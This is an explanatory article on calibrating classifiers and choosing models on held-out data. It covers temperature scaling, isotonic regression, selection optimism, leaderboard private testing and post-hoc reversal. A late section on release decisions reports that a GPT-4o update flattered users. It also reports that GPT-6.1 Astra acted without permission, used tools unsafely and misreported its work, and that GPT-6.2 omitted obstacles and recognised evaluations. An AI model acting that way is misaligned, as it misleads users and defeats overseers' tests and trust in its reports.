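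A network that gives too much probability to cats, whatever the photograph, needs a correction that can lower the cat logit without changing the others. Matrix scaling can also use one class's logit to correct another's, for instance by lowering the dog logit whenever the fox logit is high.

This extra flexibility can change the predicted class. For example, if the intercept for the first class is −2.5, logits of 4, 2 and 0 become 1.5, 2 and 0, and the prediction switches from the first class to the second. Mattei and Loureiro prove that any calibrator of this linear form that keeps the predicted class for every possible set of logits is equivalent to temperature scaling. Adding flexibility without affecting accuracy therefore requires a nonlinear function.

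Changing a classifier's answers can correct errors, but a very accurate classifier has few errors to correct and many right answers that could become wrong. For such models, Mattei and Loureiro recommend temperature scaling, which leaves the answers unchanged, over the larger linear calibrators.

Dirichlet calibration, which Kull, Perello Nieto and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Temperature Scaling*, derived as a multiclass version of beta calibration, has the same form but starts from the logarithms of the probabilities:

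q = softmax(W ln p + b)

Like matrix scaling, Dirichlet calibration has k² + k parameters for k classes. It doesn't need logits, so it works for any classifier that outputs probabilities, such as a random forest. Its developers fit it by minimizing log loss plus a penalty on the intercepts and off-diagonal weights, which discourages corrections that mix classes unless the data clearly support them.

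### Mixtures and input-dependent temperatures

Ensemble temperature scaling is one of the nonlinear options. The formula, as *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) gives it, is a weighted average of three predictions:

q = w₁·softmax(z / T) + w₂·p + w₃·(1/k)

The first is the tempered prediction, the second is the original one, and the third gives every class the same probability. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so the developer fits three numbers, T and two of the weights. With T = 2 and weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the logits 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.672, 0.228 and 0.100. No part of the mixture reverses the order of the classes, so the predicted class stays the same. The uniform part keeps every probability above w₃/k, which limits the damage when the network is confidently wrong.

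*Mix-n-Match* (2020), which introduced the method, proposes that a calibrator should keep the model's accuracy, need little data and be able to represent many kinds of correction. Temperature scaling does well on only the first two.

Ensemble temperature scaling needs only one network, despite its name. For an actual ensemble of networks, *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* distinguishes fitting a temperature for each member before averaging from fitting one shared temperature for the ensemble. Calibrating every member doesn't guarantee that their average prediction is calibrated.

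Another nonlinear option is to let the temperature depend on the input:

q = softmax(z / T(x))

Here T(x) is the positive output of a small neural network, which the developer trains on the calibration set, usually with log loss. The method has as many parameters as that network. It still divides all of an input's logits by the same positive number, so no answer changes. In the running example, temperatures of 1.58 for the confident group and 0.66 for the hesitant group would give confidences of exactly 0.80 and 0.65.

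This does require some feature of the input, or of its logits, that shows which temperature it needs. Nor would it cure the overlap problem, because the correct second breed would still get no more than the 998 irrelevant classes. (Some calibrators also take account of how unfamiliar an input is, or reweight the calibration examples, but those are aimed at data that have changed.)

### Histogram binning, isotonic regression and splines

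The remaining methods don't assume a particular curve. Histogram binning divides the range of predicted probabilities into M bins and replaces every prediction in a bin with the share of positive cases there. With fixed bins, it has M parameters, and fitting it only requires counting. In the running example, one bin for 0.9 and one for 0.6 would return 0.80 and 0.65. The output can take only M values, so predictions of 0.81 and 0.89 may become identical and lose their ranking.

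Isotonic regression chooses the bins from the data. It finds the non-decreasing function with the smallest squared error on the calibration set. The standard algorithm, pooling adjacent violators, sorts the examples by score and starts with each outcome as its own estimate. Wherever an estimate is higher than the next one, it replaces both with their average, weighted by the number of examples, and repeats until no such pair is left.

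| Score | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After the first pooling | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| After the second pooling | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

The second and third outcomes are in the wrong order, so the algorithm averages them to 1/2. That is higher than the fourth outcome, so it averages the second, third and fourth to 1/3. The estimates now never fall, so the algorithm stops, leaving a staircase with three steps. The number of steps is not fixed in advance and can grow with the data, up to the number of examples.

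In this example, a score of 0.9 now gets probability 1 on the evidence of a single case, and if the next such case turns out negative, the log loss is infinite. Berta and colleagues saw this happen in their experiments, where isotonic regression was the worst method on log loss but was competitive with well-implemented temperature scaling on the Brier score.

For k classes, the usual approach is to fit one calibrator per class against all the others, then divide each of the k results by their sum. With M bins per class, histogram binning has M × k parameters. Because each class gets its own correction, the model's predicted class can change. Guo and colleagues found that the binning methods tended to lower accuracy. Some later variants of isotonic regression leave the predicted class unchanged.

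Splines are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces that join at points called knots. One way of using them starts by sorting the predictions by confidence. Let H(t) be the number of right answers among the least confident fraction t of the predictions, divided by the total number of predictions. The slope of H at any point is the accuracy at that level of confidence, so the developer fits a spline to H and takes its derivative:

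q = H′(t)

In the running example, the least confident 40 of 100 predictions include 26 right answers, so H rises from 0 to 0.26 and the slope is 0.26 / 0.4 = 0.65. Over the remaining 60%, H rises by 0.48, a slope of 0.80. With real data, a smooth curve avoids the jumps of a staircase. A common choice is a natural cubic spline, which has as many free parameters as knots, typically a handful, and is fitted by least squares.

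### Flexibility against the size of the calibration set

A calibrator with more parameters can fit the true pattern of errors more closely, but it can also fit noise in the calibration set. In multiclass methods, the number of parameters can grow quickly with the number of classes.

| Calibrator | 10 classes | 100 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ensemble temperature scaling | 3 | 3 | 3 |
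| Vector scaling | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Histogram binning, 15 bins per class | 150 | 1,500 | 15,000 |
| Matrix scaling, Dirichlet calibration | 110 | 10,100 | 1,001,000 |

Guo and colleagues used 5,000 held-out photographs each from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, matrix scaling reduced the ECE of a 110-layer ResNet from 4.6% to 1.0%, close to the 0.8% from temperature scaling. On CIFAR-100, matrix scaling had twice as many parameters as there were held-out photographs, and it raised the ECE of the same type of network from 16.5% to 25.5%.

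A penalty on large corrections can prevent much of this. Berta and colleagues first apply temperature scaling, then fit a matrix on top of it with separate penalties for the intercepts, the diagonal and the off-diagonal weights. The penalties weaken as the calibration set grows, so the result stays close to plain temperature scaling when there are few examples and can use the whole matrix when there are many.

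They tested this on 1,365 combinations of seven model types, 65 tabular data sets with more than two classes, and three splits of each data set. Temperature scaling lowered log loss by 0.015 on average, and their penalised matrix scaling lowered it by 0.021. Unpenalised matrix scaling raised it by 0.064 and made results worse on almost half the data sets. Dirichlet calibration lowered log loss by only 0.009, but it was run with a fixed default penalty. Its inventors recommend tuning the penalty for each data set, which would have been very slow here.

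The penalised matrix was significantly better than every other method in the comparison. This is good evidence that matrix scaling need not overfit, even though the method's own developers ran the test. For deep image networks, the improvement over temperature scaling was often tiny. On CIFAR-10, the log loss of the 110-layer ResNet fell by 0.155 with the penalised matrix and by 0.149 with temperature scaling. The difference was larger for LeNet, a small, old network, whose log loss fell by 0.080 with the penalised matrix and by 0.023 with temperature scaling.

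### How well do they work on real networks?

Much of temperature scaling's popularity comes from a 2017 comparison by Guo and colleagues. They tested six calibrators on 19 pairs of network and data set, 15 with images and four with text, and fitted each calibrator on between 872 and 25,000 held-out examples. Before calibration, ECE was typically between 4 and 10%. On ImageNet, temperature scaling reduced it from 5.5 to 1.9% for a 152-layer ResNet. On a data set of 200 bird species, temperature scaling reduced it from 9.2 to 1.9%, while matrix scaling raised it to 21.1%.

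Guo and colleagues wrote that temperature scaling beat all the other methods on the image tasks. Their figures are a little less favourable. Temperature scaling had the lowest ECE for ten of the 15 image networks and none of the four text models, though the margins were usually small either way. On one news collection, where ECE was already below 1%, it raised ECE slightly. The differences among the best methods are also often smaller than the bias of binned ECE. A more solid result is that vector scaling, which fits a separate multiplier for each class, produced nearly the same multiplier for all of them. A single number was therefore nearly enough to describe those networks' overconfidence.

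They also looked for its causes. Deeper and wider networks had higher ECE, as did networks trained with less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. One network became more overconfident while training on CIFAR-100, and its log loss on test data got worse even as its error rate fell from 29% to 27%.

Newer image networks can be underconfident instead. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared six networks on ImageNet, fitting the calibrators on a random tenth of the validation photographs and testing on the rest. The three newer designs, including ConvNeXt, were underconfident. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 0.094, while the older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECEs to 0.016 and 0.021 respectively, leaving ConvNeXt slightly better calibrated. The method needed no change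 to handle underconfidence because the fitted temperature can be below 1.

Ensemble temperature scaling added little for the newer networks. An isotonic method that preserves the model's answers and a spline method both did better than the two temperature methods on all six networks. The temperature methods had little effect on one network, the Swin Transformer. So on ImageNet, at least, a single temperature doesn't fully correct the miscalibration of recent networks, and a few thousand labels are enough to fit a more flexible method. These results apply to photographs like those used for fitting. On strongly altered photographs, calibration sometimes did harm.

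The ranking didn't carry over to medical images. Hekler and colleagues tested four collections and found the two temperature methods the most reliable. On three of the four, all the methods helped less than they had on ImageNet. Scarce data may explain part of this, since the breast ultrasound collection has only 780 images, but it can't explain all of it, because the retinal collection has over 109,000. A developer with a few hundred labelled examples has good reason to start with a single temperature. With several thousand, it makes sense to fit a spline or a penalised matrix as well and compare their log loss on held-out examples.

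## How is a model chosen on held-out data, and how far can its score be trusted?

A developer chooses among trained models, much as among calibrators, by scoring each one on examples it hasn't seen and keeping the best. Guyon, Saffari and colleagues (2010) describe learning as two tasks, fitting parameters to the training data and then selecting a model. Selection is also a kind of fitting, because the validation examples determine which model is kept, so chance features of those examples can affect the choice.

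The standard error gives the typical size of the chance error in a measured accuracy. For a candidate with true accuracy a, scored on n independent examples, it is √(a(1 − a)/n). With a true accuracy of 90% and 1,000 examples, this is √(0.09/1,000), or 0.95 percentage points. About 95% of such measurements fall within two standard errors of the true accuracy, here between roughly 88% and 92%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many examples.

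### Cross-validation and nested cross-validation

When labels are scarce, a single validation set is either too small to be informative or leaves too little data for training. Cross-validation uses every example for both training and validation. With 500 labelled examples and five folds, the developer splits the data into five groups of 100, trains on four groups, scores the result on the fifth, and repeats this until each group has been used for scoring once. The developer then averages the five scores, which together cover all 500 examples. After doing this for every setting under consideration, the developer picks the setting with the best average and usually trains a final model with it on all 500 examples.

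The average estimates how well a way of training works, since the developer discards the five models that produced it. It tends to understate performance slightly, because each of those models learned from only 400 examples. Comparing 20 settings this way takes 100 training runs. That is rarely practical for large networks, so their developers mostly use a single validation set.

The winning setting's average is still the best of 20 noisy numbers, so it is probably too high. Nested cross-validation corrects this by adding an outer loop. The developer sets aside 100 examples, runs the entire selection on the other 400 (all 20 settings, each with its own inner cross-validation), trains the winner on those 400 and scores it on the 100 set aside. Doing this for each of the five groups takes 505 training runs. The average of the five outer scores estimates how well the whole procedure, including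 selection, works. The rounds may pick different settings, which is a sign that the data are insufficient to determine which is best.

Every step that uses the labels has to happen inside the resampling loop. *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation* discusses the common mistake of dropping the least useful predictors one by one using all the data and only then resampling. The resampling can't measure the effect of that selection, because every fold uses the same selected predictors. Suppose there are 50 patients, half of them ill, and 5,000 measurements unrelated to the illness. If a developer picks the ten measurements that best separate the ill from the healthy among all 50 patients and then cross-validates, the estimated accuracy will probably be far above 50%, although no model can do better than chance on new patients.

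### Do two candidates really differ?

Suppose candidate A gets 91% of 1,000 validation examples right and candidate B gets 90%. If the developer had scored them on separate sets of 1,000, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.3 points, so a one-point gap could easily be due to chance. But developers usually score candidates on the same examples, which allows a paired comparison that uses only the examples that exactly one candidate gets right.

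Say A and B disagree on 40 examples, with A right on 25 and B on 15. With b wins for A and c wins for B, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

which is 0.63 points here, less than half of the unpaired figure. The gap is still unconvincing. If the two were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and 40 tosses give a split at least as uneven as 25 to 15 about 15% of the time. Had they disagreed on only ten examples and A been right on all ten, the gap would still be one point, but chance would produce such a split only about once in 500 times.

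The same idea works for any score that averages over examples, such as log loss or the Brier score. The developer takes the difference between the two candidates' scores on each example, then divides the standard deviation of these differences by √n. AUROC and ECE aren't simple averages, so developers usually use the bootstrap for them, recomputing the difference on many random resamples of the examples.

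These tests compare two finished models, so they don't show whether the winning model's training settings would win again with another random seed. They are also valid only if the developer picked the pair before seeing the scores. Twenty equally good candidates form 190 pairs, and a test with a 5% false alarm rate would wrongly report a difference in nine or ten of them on average.

### Why the winner's score is too high

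Write the measured score of candidate i as Sᵢ = μᵢ + εᵢ, where μᵢ is its true accuracy and εᵢ is the luck of the validation examples, which averages zero. Let w be the candidate with the highest measured score. Then

E[S_w] = E[max Sᵢ] ≥ max μᵢ ≥ E[μ_w]

The first inequality holds because the highest score is always at least as high as the score of the truly best candidate, which equals that candidate's true accuracy on average. The second holds because the winner can't be better than the truly best candidate. So the winner's score is, on average, at least as high as its true accuracy, and strictly higher whenever luck can change which candidate wins. This average difference is the optimism of the selected score.

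It is easiest to calculate when all N candidates are equally good and their errors are independent. If σ is the standard error of each score, the best score is on average about

μ + σ·m_N

where m_N is the average of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. For 20 candidates m_N is 1.87, so in the earlier example, with a true accuracy of 90% and 1,000 validation examples, the best one shows about 90 + 0.95 × 1.87 = 91.8%.

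| Equal candidates, 90% accurate | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m_N | 0 | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.51 |
| Expected best score (%) | 90.0 | 90.5 | 91.1 | 91.5 | 91.8 | 92.4 |

The optimism grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from 20 to 100 candidates adds only 0.6 points, while cutting the validation set from 1,000 examples to 250 would double the optimism.

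Real candidates differ in quality, so selection usually helps. Suppose their true accuracies vary around 90% with a standard deviation of 0.95 points, the same as the standard error. The highest-scoring of 20 would score about 92.5% on average and have a true accuracy of about 91.3%, so half of its lead over the average candidate would be real.

The more correlated the candidates' errors are, the smaller the optimism. If a validation set happens to contain many blurred photographs, all 20 candidates lose points together and none gains on the others. When the errors of any two candidates have correlation ρ, the expected best score is μ + σ√(1 − ρ)·m_N. If two candidates with 90% accuracy were independent, exactly one of them would be right on roughly 180 of 1,000 examples. If that number were only 40 for every pair, as it is for A and B above, ρ would be about 0.78 and the expected best score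 of 20 would be 90.8% instead of 91.8%. Shared errors don't favour the winner on average, but they still make every score uncertain, so the whole group may look better or worse than it is.

A fresh test set removes the optimism that selection adds to the validation score, because chance features of the test data did not affect which model was chosen. This holds only until someone uses the test result to choose or change a model. If a developer tests three finalists and reports the best, the test set has served as a second validation set, and the reported score is optimistic again.

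Noise also affects which model is chosen. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, divide the error of a selection criterion into bias and variance, and argue that low variance matters at least as much as low bias. A criterion that underestimates every candidate by two points still ranks them correctly, while an unbiased but noisy one may not. The risk of a poor choice is greatest with little data and many settings to tune, because the scores are noisier and more settings can score well by chance. Cawley and Talbot found that the effects of this over-fitting were often as large as the differences between learning algorithms. Researchers who tune their own method extensively and evaluate it on the same data could therefore report an improvement that doesn't exist.

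### What years of reuse did to public test sets

Public benchmarks seem to encourage this on a large scale. For years, researchers compared image classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs, then published and built on those that scored well. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues measured the effect by building new test sets, following the original procedures for collecting the photographs as closely as they could.

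Accuracy on the new test sets fell by 3 to 15 points for CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 for ImageNet, far more than sampling error could explain. But the order of the models hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test set corresponded to more than one point on the new one. If researchers had been overfitting to the old test images, we would expect later gains to shrink or vanish on the new ones. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute the drop to slightly harder images in the new sets, not to reuse of the old ones.

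These results suggest that rankings on held-out data can be trusted, at least for image classifiers of that period. Correlated errors may be part of the reason, since they make it less likely that one model ranks above another by luck. The scores themselves are much less reliable. ImageNet models scored more than ten points lower on new data collected in a careful attempt to match the original. Choosing a model for data that are known to differ is even harder.

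### Private testing on a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, an influential leaderboard, ranks language models by users' votes rather than by scores on a fixed test set. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The leaderboard turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two ratings determines how often one language model should beat the other. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the time.

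Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that a few companies could test many variants privately and publish only the score they liked best. Using data collected from the site between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta before its Llama 4 release, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. Meta's total was 43 when they included a separate leaderboard for vision.

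To see how much luck alone could contribute to a rating, they entered the same model twice under different names. One copy of their Aya-Vision-8B was rated 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Two variants of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

The 17-point gap between identical copies is ordinary chance variation. If their margins of about 21 points are 95% intervals, each rating has a standard error of nearly 11, and chance would produce a gap this large about one time in four. With that standard error, the formula above implies that the highest-rated of 27 equally good variants would be rated about 20 points too high. The errors are also probably closer to independent here than on a fixed test set, because each variant is tested with different prompts, opponents and voters. The correlation that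 limits optimism on ImageNet therefore does little to limit it on the Arena.

The paper's simulations are harder to rely on because Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants in one part of the paper, but about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Several of them also disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on the simulations or on who the researchers work for, but it tested only one pair.

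Testing several variants is normal development work, and the best-scoring one may really be better. But the published score is the same one used to select the variant, and some competitors had 27 attempts while others had one. Publishing only a score from fresh votes, collected after the choice, would remove the effect of luck in the selection. Singh and colleagues propose stricter rules that would ban withdrawing scores and set a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time.

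A company can also train its model on the Arena's own prompts, which fresh votes wouldn't reveal. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from 0 to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test set built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little. The gain is real, so it would persist on new Arena prompts, but it is little evidence of how useful the model is elsewhere.

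### Choosing on several criteria at once

So far each candidate has had one score. A deployed model usually has to be fast, cheap and safe as well as accurate, and the best candidate on one of these measures is often not the best on another. Here are five invented image classifiers as an example.

| Candidate | Accuracy (%) | Time per photograph (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 92.0 | 80 |
| B | 91.5 | 40 |
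| C | 90.5 | 35 |
| D | 90.0 | 15 |
| E | 89.5 | 20 |

D is more accurate and faster than E, so there is no reason to choose E if only accuracy and speed matter. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The undominated candidates, A to D here, form the Pareto front. Finding them doesn't require deciding which criterion matters more, but it still leaves four candidates to choose from.

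One way to finish the selection is to set a constraint on one criterion and maximise the other. B wins if the system must answer within 50 milliseconds, and C wins if it must answer within 35. Another way is to use a weighted score, such as accuracy minus a fixed penalty for each millisecond. A wins at a penalty of 0.01 points per millisecond, B at 0.05, and D at 0.1. C cannot win at any penalty because B or D always scores higher, so a weighted score can miss candidates that a constraint would select.

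A weighted score allows a large gain in one respect to offset a loss in another, which suits cost and speed. A constraint rules out any model that misses a set threshold, however well it does otherwise, and that is usually what people want for safety. The choice of threshold can matter as much as the choice of weights.

Because measurements are noisy, a candidate that only just meets a limit on false alarms may have done so by luck, so it makes sense to leave a margin or recheck the candidate on fresh data. Dominance rules out fewer candidates as criteria are added. If the criteria are unrelated, on average 3.6 of 20 candidates are undominated on two criteria and 7.3 on three. If one of the criteria is log loss, the ranking may depend on whether the developer has calibrated the candidates first.

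### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described two release decisions in enough detail to show its criteria. One was to release an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April because it was sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

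OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before it launched a model update. The offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test prompts, generally looked good, including those for behaviour. Users also seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gave it to a small number of people and compared measures such as thumbs-up ratings and usage. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good evaluation and A/B test results and decided to launch.

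The problem was in what the A/B test measured, so a larger test would hardly have helped. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believes this and other changes weakened the reward that had kept sycophancy in check. It then used similar ratings to help decide whether to release the model. If people tend to rate agreeable answers higher, training on their ratings makes a model more agreeable, and testing it on their ratings makes this look like an improvement. The selection criterion had the same bias as the training signal, even though the selection data were new.

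The update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. Such changes can interact, so the developer has to evaluate the final combination.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule its expert testers. That is fair in hindsight, and OpenAI says much the same. But it would also help to know how often testers had felt that something was off in updates that turned out fine, and OpenAI doesn't give that number. The more dependable lesson is probably that a known risk needs its own measurement before launch. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy to its release tests and block launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the A/B results are good. In the terms used above, this makes behaviour a constraint, so good results elsewhere can no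 longer outweigh it.

### GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026

OpenAI applied such a constraint in September 2026, when it dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what work it had done. In internal tests, the model had shown more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes continued without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and misreported what it had or hadn't done.

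Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* says that the new model was also more capable at complex tasks and less prone to stopping before a task is finished, which OpenAI calls "model laziness". Neither GPT-6.1 Astra nor its predecessor was better in every respect, and Jain described the choice as a trade-off. A weighted score that valued finished tasks highly enough could have favoured the new model. Finishing tasks and respecting limits may also be hard to separate, because a model that pushes through obstacles will sometimes push through ones it should respect.

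The new model was compared with a fairly high standard, its predecessor GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had described earlier that month as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Without that measurement, OpenAI would have had less reason to see the new model's behaviour as a step backwards.

It is less clear what standard GPT-6.1 had to meet, since none of the reports on Jain's remarks gives a score or a threshold. In November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as the blogger thezvi quotes it in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes the model as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. So OpenAI can't have required GPT-6.2 to match GPT-6 on every measure, and the remaining weakness is close to one of the reasons for holding back GPT-6.1.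 GPT-6.2 may well have done much better than GPT-6.1 on the same tests, but outsiders can't tell from this. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, agrees with the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 but objects to a private company making it.

The system card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated. Everything above about standard errors and fresh test sets assumes that a candidate model behaves the same in tests as in real use. If a model behaves better whenever it detects a test, its score will be too high. Collecting more examples won't correct this, and a fresh test set will help only if the model can't tell it from real use.

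## Should candidates be compared before or after calibration?

Developers usually pick the best candidate and then calibrate only that one. Ranjan, Garg and colleagues call this naive selection in *Post-Hoc Reversal* (2024). It assumes that the candidate with the best raw score would still be best if the developer calibrated them all.

That can fail even in a tiny example. Among the 100 predictions used earlier, a constant confidence of 0.74 had a slightly better Brier score than the classifier, but correcting the classifier's confidences put it ahead. Ranjan and colleagues call this a post-hoc reversal. If L is a candidate's raw loss and L* its loss after the correction, then A and B show a reversal when

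L(A) < L(B) but L*(A) > L*(B)

A developer who compares raw losses picks A and deploys the worse system.

### Averaging weights and averaging predictions

Calibration isn't the only thing developers do to a finished model. Weight averaging takes K checkpoints from one training run and averages each weight over them:

θ̄ = (θ₁ + … + θ_K) / K

Averaging checkpoints produces a single network, which takes no more compute to run than any one checkpoint. In Ranjan and colleagues' version, choosing epoch 60 means averaging all the checkpoints from epochs 1 to 60.

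An ensemble keeps several networks and averages their predictions. The members usually have the same design and differ only in their random seeds. Suppose one member gives the true class a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5. Their log losses are 0.105 and 0.693, or 0.399 on average. The averaged probability is 0.7, and its log loss is only 0.357. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* gives the general rule for losses of this kind:

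ensemble loss = average loss of the members − ambiguity

The ambiguity is never negative, and it grows as the members disagree more. Members that are slightly worse individually can therefore form a better ensemble if they disagree enough, which is one way a reversal can arise. The drawback is that M members take about M times as much computation to train and run as one. An ensemble also needs its own temperature, because averaging calibrated members can leave it underconfident, as *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026) found for every ensemble it tested.

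### Reversals on noisy labels

Ranjan and colleagues looked for reversals in CIFAR-10-N, which consists of the CIFAR-10 photographs relabeled by ordinary people. Each photograph has three new labels, and the noisiest version of the data uses a wrong one if any of the three is wrong, so about 40% of its labels are wrong. The researchers trained eight copies of an 18-layer ResNet for 100 epochs and measured the test error after each epoch for the single networks and for an ensemble of the eight weight-averaged networks.

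The single networks had their lowest error near epoch 5, while the ensemble had its lowest near epoch 60, long after its individual members had begun to get worse.

Test results can't be used to choose an epoch, so Ranjan and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing on validation data. Naive selection used each network's own best epoch, which was 10 on average. Post-hoc selection, as they call it, used the epoch at which the complete ensemble did best, which was 24. At the later epoch, the single networks had a higher error (49.7% against 46.8%), but the ensemble had a lower one (42.9% against 44.3%). This gain of 1.4 points is larger than it looks, because the test labels were as noisy as the training labels and even a classifier that recognised every object would have had an error of about 40%.

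The gain was larger on satellite images, which the networks sorted into 62 types of land use. A single network had a test error of 43.2%. Averaging and ensembling after naive selection reduced it to 37.9%, and post-hoc selection reduced it to 34.9%. When the validation and test images came from different distributions than the training images, post-hoc selection reduced the error from 46.7% to 41.6%.

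Raw losses would have led to the wrong choice on the satellite images. The single networks had a log loss of 1.58 after two epochs, the point chosen by naive selection, and 2.83 at epoch 50, the point chosen by post-hoc selection. After averaging, ensembling and temperature scaling, the loss was 1.49 for the two-epoch choice and 1.31 for the 50-epoch choice.

Other rankings also reversed when networks were combined. On the noisiest CIFAR-10 labels, the best width for a single network was about a fifth of the best width for a weight-averaged ensemble. On the satellite images, keeping the size of the weight updates constant throughout training gave the worst single networks and the best combined ones.

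### Why mislabelled examples matter

Ranjan and colleagues attribute the reversals to how networks learn wrong labels. A network learns patterns from correctly labelled examples, and these patterns also hold for new data. Later it memorises the wrong labels too, which raises its test error even while it is still learning useful patterns from the other examples. Averaging removes much of what was memorised because it is unstable. The network's predictions changed from one epoch to the next about twice as often on mislabelled training examples as on correctly labelled ones. Weight averaging made the network fit the correct labels better and the wrong labels worse.

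They also trained 16 small networks to separate two artificial spirals, with 20% of the labels flipped. The individual networks' decision boundaries had spikes around the mislabelled points, and the ensemble's was much smoother. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each network trained on a random half of the points. Any given wrong label was missing from the training data of about half the networks, so averaging was bound to dilute it. The measurements on CIFAR-10-N don't have this problem.

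This can happen even when the labels are correct. Some satellite images don't show what a building is for, and most sentences can continue in several acceptable ways. Ranjan and colleagues found reversals while fine-tuning LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from 2023, on chat conversations. With an ensemble, it predicted 30.2% of tokens wrongly after naive selection and 28.9% after post-hoc selection. Without an ensemble, the effect on general knowledge was small. Weight averaging, temperature scaling and post-hoc selection together raised the average score on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, from 46.6% for the unmodified networks to 47.0%.

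### What temperature scaling adds by itself

Temperature scaling never changes a single network's answer, so it can't explain any of the gains in accuracy for single networks. (It can change an ensemble's answer if the developer scales the members before averaging them.) But it can reverse a ranking by loss. On the satellite images, it changed which of two learning-rate schedules had the lower log loss after 50 epochs.

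Late in training, a network can keep lowering its training loss just by raising its confidence. If a training label is wrong, the network becomes confidently wrong on similar new examples, which raises the test loss but leaves the error unchanged. Test loss and error can then move in opposite directions for many epochs. In the CIFAR-10-N experiments, the best temperature rose as training went on, and dividing the logits by it made test loss and error move together again.

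The work of Ranjan and colleagues bears directly on when to calibrate, but its main comparisons always combine temperature scaling with weight averaging, and often with ensembling too. Their figures of three and five points support choosing a model after all the steps that follow training, but don't separate out the contribution of calibration.

### Refinement error as the lowest loss a calibrator can reach

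In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta and colleagues study temperature scaling separately and explain why it can reverse a ranking. A proper loss is the sum of calibration error and refinement error, as described earlier. They prove that for any model f

refinement error = min over g of Risk(g∘f)

calibration error = Risk(f) − min over g of Risk(g∘f)

Here Risk is the expected proper loss on new data, and g can be any function that turns one set of class probabilities into another.

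A calibrator receives only the model's prediction, so it must give the same output for all inputs with that prediction. A proper loss is lowest when that output matches how often each class occurs among those inputs. The output is then perfectly calibrated, and the remaining loss is refinement error.

The theorem makes refinement error much easier to estimate. A developer can fit a calibrator and measure the remaining loss, without using bins, which fail when there are many classes. But in practice g must be restricted, because nearly every prediction in a validation set is unique. An unrestricted g could map each prediction to its own label, and every candidate would appear to have zero loss. Berta and colleagues therefore use temperature scaling, which has one parameter.

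The loss after temperature scaling overestimates a model's refinement error if one temperature can't correct all of the model's miscalibration. This matters little to someone who plans to deploy the model with temperature scaling, since that loss is what they want to minimise.

### Why the lowest raw loss is a compromise

Suppose calibration error reaches its minimum early in training and refinement error reaches its minimum later. At the first minimum, calibration error is momentarily flat and refinement error is still falling, so their sum is falling. At the second, refinement error is flat and calibration error is rising, so the sum is rising. The sum is therefore lowest at some point between the two, where neither error is at its minimum.

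| Epoch | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Refinement error | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Raw loss | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

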